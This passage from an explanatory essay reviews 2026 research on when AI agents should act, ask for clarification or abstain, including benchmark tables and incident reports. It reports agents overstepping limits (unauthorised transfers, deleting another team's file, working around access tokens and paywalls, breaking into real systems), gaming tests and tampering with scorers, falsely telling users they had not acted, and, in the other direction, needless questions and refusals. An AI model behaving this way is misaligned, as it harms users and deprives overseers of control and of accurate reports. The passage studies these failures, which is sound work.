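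The main score, paired accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the agent gets both tasks right. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability $q$ gets both tasks right with probability $q(1-q)$, which is at most 25%. The score therefore penalises recklessness and needless refusal equally.

About half of the pairs involve a change, such as sending an email or deleting a file. For these, a program checks whether the agent made the change, and a language model judges whether its final message refused or asked for clarification. An agent that silently stops halfway fails the task.

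Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, all available by May 2026:

| Model | Acted when it should | Abstained when it should | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The best score was 59.5%, and 13 models scored below 50%. Only Claude Opus 4.7 was better at abstaining than at acting.

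The two skills, acting and abstaining, are almost unrelated. If they were independent, paired accuracy would be about 48%, the product of the two averages, which is close to the actual 45.7%. Newer versions of Claude and Gemini were better at abstaining than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 percentage points. The GPT-5 and DeepSeek models improved at acting but became worse at abstaining, so better task performance doesn't automatically bring better judgement about when to stop.

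Performance also depended on the reason for holding back. These are the averages across the 17 models:

| Reason to abstain | When the agent can notice it | Both right |
|---|---|---|
| The request lacks a necessary detail | Before using tools | 51% |
| The requested action is ambiguous | Before using tools | 39% |
| The user's requirements conflict | Before using tools | 33% |
| The action has high stakes | Before using tools | 36% |
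| The agent lacks a necessary tool | Before using tools | 67% |
| A tool fails | During the task | 56% |
| Sources of evidence conflict | During the task | 28% |
| A new risk emerges | During the task | 55% |

The first three rows concern what the user wants, which is where uncertainty about the reward should help most. The agents were worse at noticing that they didn't know what the user wanted (41% on average) than at noticing that a tool was missing or failing (61% on average across two rows).

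In one task, a user asks the agent to cancel a flight and book another, but the instructions for the new booking contradict each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, which would have left the user without a flight. They could have found the contradiction beforehand by reading the request.

Across all tasks that called for abstaining, the agents abstained correctly in 59.9% of runs. In 19.7% they went ahead as if nothing were wrong, and in 17.8% they held back without telling the user. In the remaining 2.6%, or 115 runs, they acted but told the user they had not. This last outcome is the most dangerous because the user has no reason to check for damage.

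When the reason to stop emerged during the task, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the relevant information. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised transfers of $500 after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. Three models tried to send $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

The agents were no more careful in tasks where their actions would change something. They abstained correctly in 58.5% of those tasks and 61.8% of the tasks that only called for information. A sensible agent would ask more readily before an irreversible action. Suppose a question takes a minute of the user's time, worth 1 point. If buying the wrong shirt loses 10 points, the agent should ask when the chance of error exceeds 10%. If wrongly cancelling a flight loses 500 points, it should ask when the chance exceeds 0.2%.

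This is Grade 1 evidence. A language model generated the sandboxes and tasks, but three people each checked 100 pairs and judged at least 94% of them well designed. Each model attempted each task only once, so the 0.1-point gap between the top two doesn't show which is better. The results predate models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

### Questions that can't change the decision

Some newer models have the opposite problem, at least when they don't have tools. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models avoid unnecessary questions. Suppose a group looking for an apartment hasn't said whether it cares more about space or light. If the same apartment is best either way, the agent should choose it. If the best apartment depends on the answer, it should ask. If no apartment fits the group's budget and commute, asking won't help, and it should propose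 relaxing one of those limits.

Let $\Gamma(p)$ be the set of acceptable actions if the user's full preferences are $p$. The agent should act without asking whenever at least one action is acceptable under every plausible $p$:

$$\bigcap_{p}\Gamma(p) \neq \varnothing$$

Similarly, the delivery robot in the first section gains from asking only because grass and a planted bed call for different routes.

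Li and colleagues wrote 4,320 problems of four kinds: choosing apartments, scheduling meetings, allocating objects, and matching people with one another. Half of them called for an action, and the other half called for a question or a change to the constraints. A solver worked out the correct decision for each. GPT-6-Astra chose correctly in 92.6% of cases, but its errors were very uneven:

| Model | Errors when it should have acted | Errors when it should have asked or relaxed a limit |
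|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 303 of 2,160 (14%) | 18 of 2,160 (1%) |
| Claude-5-Sonnet | 468 of 2,160 (22%) | 83 of 2,160 (4%) |

Both models nearly always detected real obstacles, but they often asked questions or proposed changes that weren't necessary. An agent that asks too many questions wastes people's time, and its users may start approving its requests without reading them.

Much of the problem came from the wording of the prompt. In a second experiment with 540 pairs of problems, GPT-6-Astra made both decisions in a pair correctly 77% of the time. When the prompt specified exactly what each kind of response had to contain, that figure rose to 98%. The extra wording gave no information about the user's preferences, so the model must have been able to solve most of these problems already.

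These results don't show that current agents are too cautious when they use tools. The models in this study chose from a list of responses to a single, self-contained problem. In *AgentAbstain*, models had to notice a problem in the middle of a longer job, and most erred towards acting. Both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-OSS 120B, but the other OpenAI and Anthropic models in this study were newer than those in *AgentAbstain*. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned towards acting in *AgentAbstain* but intervened unnecessarily in many of this study's problems, so the difference in tasks probably explains at least part of the contrast.

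### Asking an agent how unsure it is

Unlike these two studies, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) used the agents' own estimates of uncertainty. Agents wrote down two numbers at each step. Action confidence is how likely the agent thinks its next action is to help. Request uncertainty is 0 if the request settles every detail, 0.5 if it leaves open a choice about which the user probably has a preference, and 1 if critical details are missing. If request uncertainty is 0.5 or higher, the agent has to ask the user for clarification.

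The two numbers can differ a lot. If a user asks for a black leather jacket in a large shop, the request is clear, but the agent may have low confidence in its choice because many jackets fit the description. If the request is "find me a shirt", the agent may easily find one and still not know which shirt the user would like. A single confidence score doesn't distinguish these situations.

Matsnev tested five models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, in a simulated online shop and a simulated household. Half of the requests lacked details, as in "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about an incomplete request, it received the full version and continued. For comparison, Matsnev also tested two methods in which the agent gives only one confidence score. In one of them, the agent can see its earlier scores.

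The main measure, F1, combines precision $P$, the share of the agent's questions that concerned incomplete requests, with recall $R$, the share of incomplete requests that it asked about:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Averaged over the five models, the results were:

| Method | F1, shop | F1, household | Tasks completed, all five test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | 0.18 | 0.39 | 28.6% |
| One score, with memory | 0.21 | 0.50 | 27.8% |
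| Two scores | 0.46 | 0.68 | 27.0% |

In the household, adding the second score improved F1 by 73% over the method with one score and by 36% over the version with memory. An agent that asked about every request would have an F1 of 0.67, because it would catch every incomplete request and half of its questions would be justified. The method with two scores scores only slightly higher than this in the household, and in the shop only one of the five models beats 0.67.

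The published rates imply that, in the shop, DeepSeek with one score asked questions about 5 of the 50 incomplete requests and 31 of the 50 complete ones. With two scores, it asked questions about 35 of the incomplete requests and 29 of the complete ones. The second score prompted many more useful questions but removed hardly any useless ones. DeepSeek may have asked the useless questions because it had trouble finding a product that matched every detail.

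The agents completed a slightly smaller share of tasks as they had more to report. Matsnev attributes this to agents spending their limited reasoning on whether the request was clear. The average fall of 1.6 points could easily be chance with about 2,500 tasks per method. GPT-5.1's completion rate on simulations of real websites fell much further, from 32.1% to 19.2%.

The confidence scores were unreliable. GPT-5.1 was overconfident with every method in every test, and the average gap between its confidence and its success rate ranged from 0.24 to 0.66. Combining the scores from all the steps in a household task predicted failure very well, but random numbers worked about as well when Matsnev substituted them for the scores. This happened because failed attempts took more steps, and the combined score fell as the number of steps grew, whatever the agent had written.

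Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. They tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, and the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number.

Accurate confidence at each step doesn't imply accurate confidence about the whole task. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, and any error ruins the task. If the errors are independent, about 36% of attempts succeed. If the errors all occur in the same 5% of attempts, 95% succeed. If every attempt contains exactly one error, none succeed. The agent's confidence at each step could be accurate in all three cases, so a user deciding whether to let it continue would also need to know which case applies.

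### Uncertainty in training

Matsnev prompts agents to report their uncertainty, but suggests training them to do it instead. Matsnev gives the example of SAGE-Agent, whose developers trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a reward that depends on how certain the agent is. The model's accuracy in deciding when to ask for clarification rose from 36.5% to 65.2%.

This shows that training can make an agent better at choosing when to ask for clarification. But a reward that accounts for the agent's certainty is still a single reward, not a posterior over rewards or an ensemble of reward models. SAGE-Agent's result also concerns clarification, not harm.

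None of the studies described here compares the number of harmful actions taken by the same tool-using agent when trained with and without uncertainty about its reward. The reward-model ensembles in the earlier experiments improved the scores of written answers, which is weak evidence about how safely an agent that can delete files will act. A reward model for such an agent has to score a long series of actions and their side effects, some of which the agent's final message may not mention.

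A useful comparison would include both unclear requests and clear prohibitions. If the benefit comes from uncertainty about people's wishes, harm should decrease mainly when requests are unclear. If it decreases equally in both cases, the training has probably made the agent less willing to act in general. Researchers would also have to count completed tasks, because an agent that does nothing causes no direct harm.

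### When the restriction was clear

Uncertainty about the reward can prevent a failure in real use only if the agent had reason to be unsure. Incident collections rarely record whether it did. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, contains 3,607 user reports. A language model classified 43.4% of them as overeagerness and 17.2% as destructive actions, and rated the harm as severe in 121 cases. "Overeagerness" could describe an agent that guessed what an unclear request meant or one that ignored a clear limit. Nobody has verified the reports, and there is no count of the tasks that went well.

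METR, a group that evaluates AI models, has collected 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. The collection includes only cases in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention, so it can't show how common misunderstandings are. In 25 of the cases, the agent both went beyond its task and deceived someone.

Standardised tests give better rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test uses 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The table shows 8 of the 20 models, with some of the rates coming from a report by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026):

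| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Rates for Google's three models in the table range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the developer alone doesn't determine the rate. The rates don't show what caused the difference, or whether any developer used uncertainty about the reward.

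Each rate also combines different kinds of failure. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion. Uncertainty about the reward could have helped here, because an agent that was unsure how much other people valued the file might have asked first. Other cases of cheating involve tampering with the program that scores the work. An agent probably doesn't need a better estimate of the user's wishes to know that the user wouldn't want this.

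It is also unclear how well such tests predict serious harm. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that small-scale cheating is a warning about high-stakes settings. That is plausible, but cheating rates alone can't confirm it. CyberScoop describes a study by Britain's AI Security Institute in which models admitted less than half the time that their rule-breaking was wrong, even when a user challenged them. More capable models were no more likely to cheat. The researchers suspected that developers' training methods were responsible.

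An explicit rejection doesn't always stop agents from cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents could see one another's work. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% still cheated.

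In theory, an agent that was unsure of its reward would treat the rejection as evidence about what people want, as the robot in the off-switch game does with an order to stop. But this works only if the agent's training teaches it to respond to such evidence. A penalty for disagreement among reward models won't discourage cheating if every model rewards work that passes the tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases that raise the same question. Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the effects of the cases it has found as minimal.

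Most of these cases were what Anthropic calls persistence, according to a summary of the report on the Korean forum PyTorchKR (2026). When Claude couldn't complete a task as instructed, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. A fee or an access token clearly shows that the owner wants to restrict access to the data, so more uncertainty about the goal would probably not have helped much. But Anthropic thinks some failures might not have happened if the tasks had stated the permitted actions and the limits on network access more clearly. In those cases, an agent that was less sure of its instructions might have asked for clarification.

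An agent can also be wrong about the facts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had a clear goal, but their instructions wrongly said that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the internet. A posterior over rewards would not have corrected the false information, although an agent that considered that the systems might be real could still have stopped.

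Anthropic then edited one of the transcripts to make it clearer that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely but still took offensive actions. In some of the original incidents, however, the models had tried to stop the task.

After the October cases, Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring. Like the fixed rule that kept the self-driving car behind the vehicle ahead, this measure works whether or not the agent detects that it should stop. An agent that books flights or sends emails for its users can't work under the same restriction.
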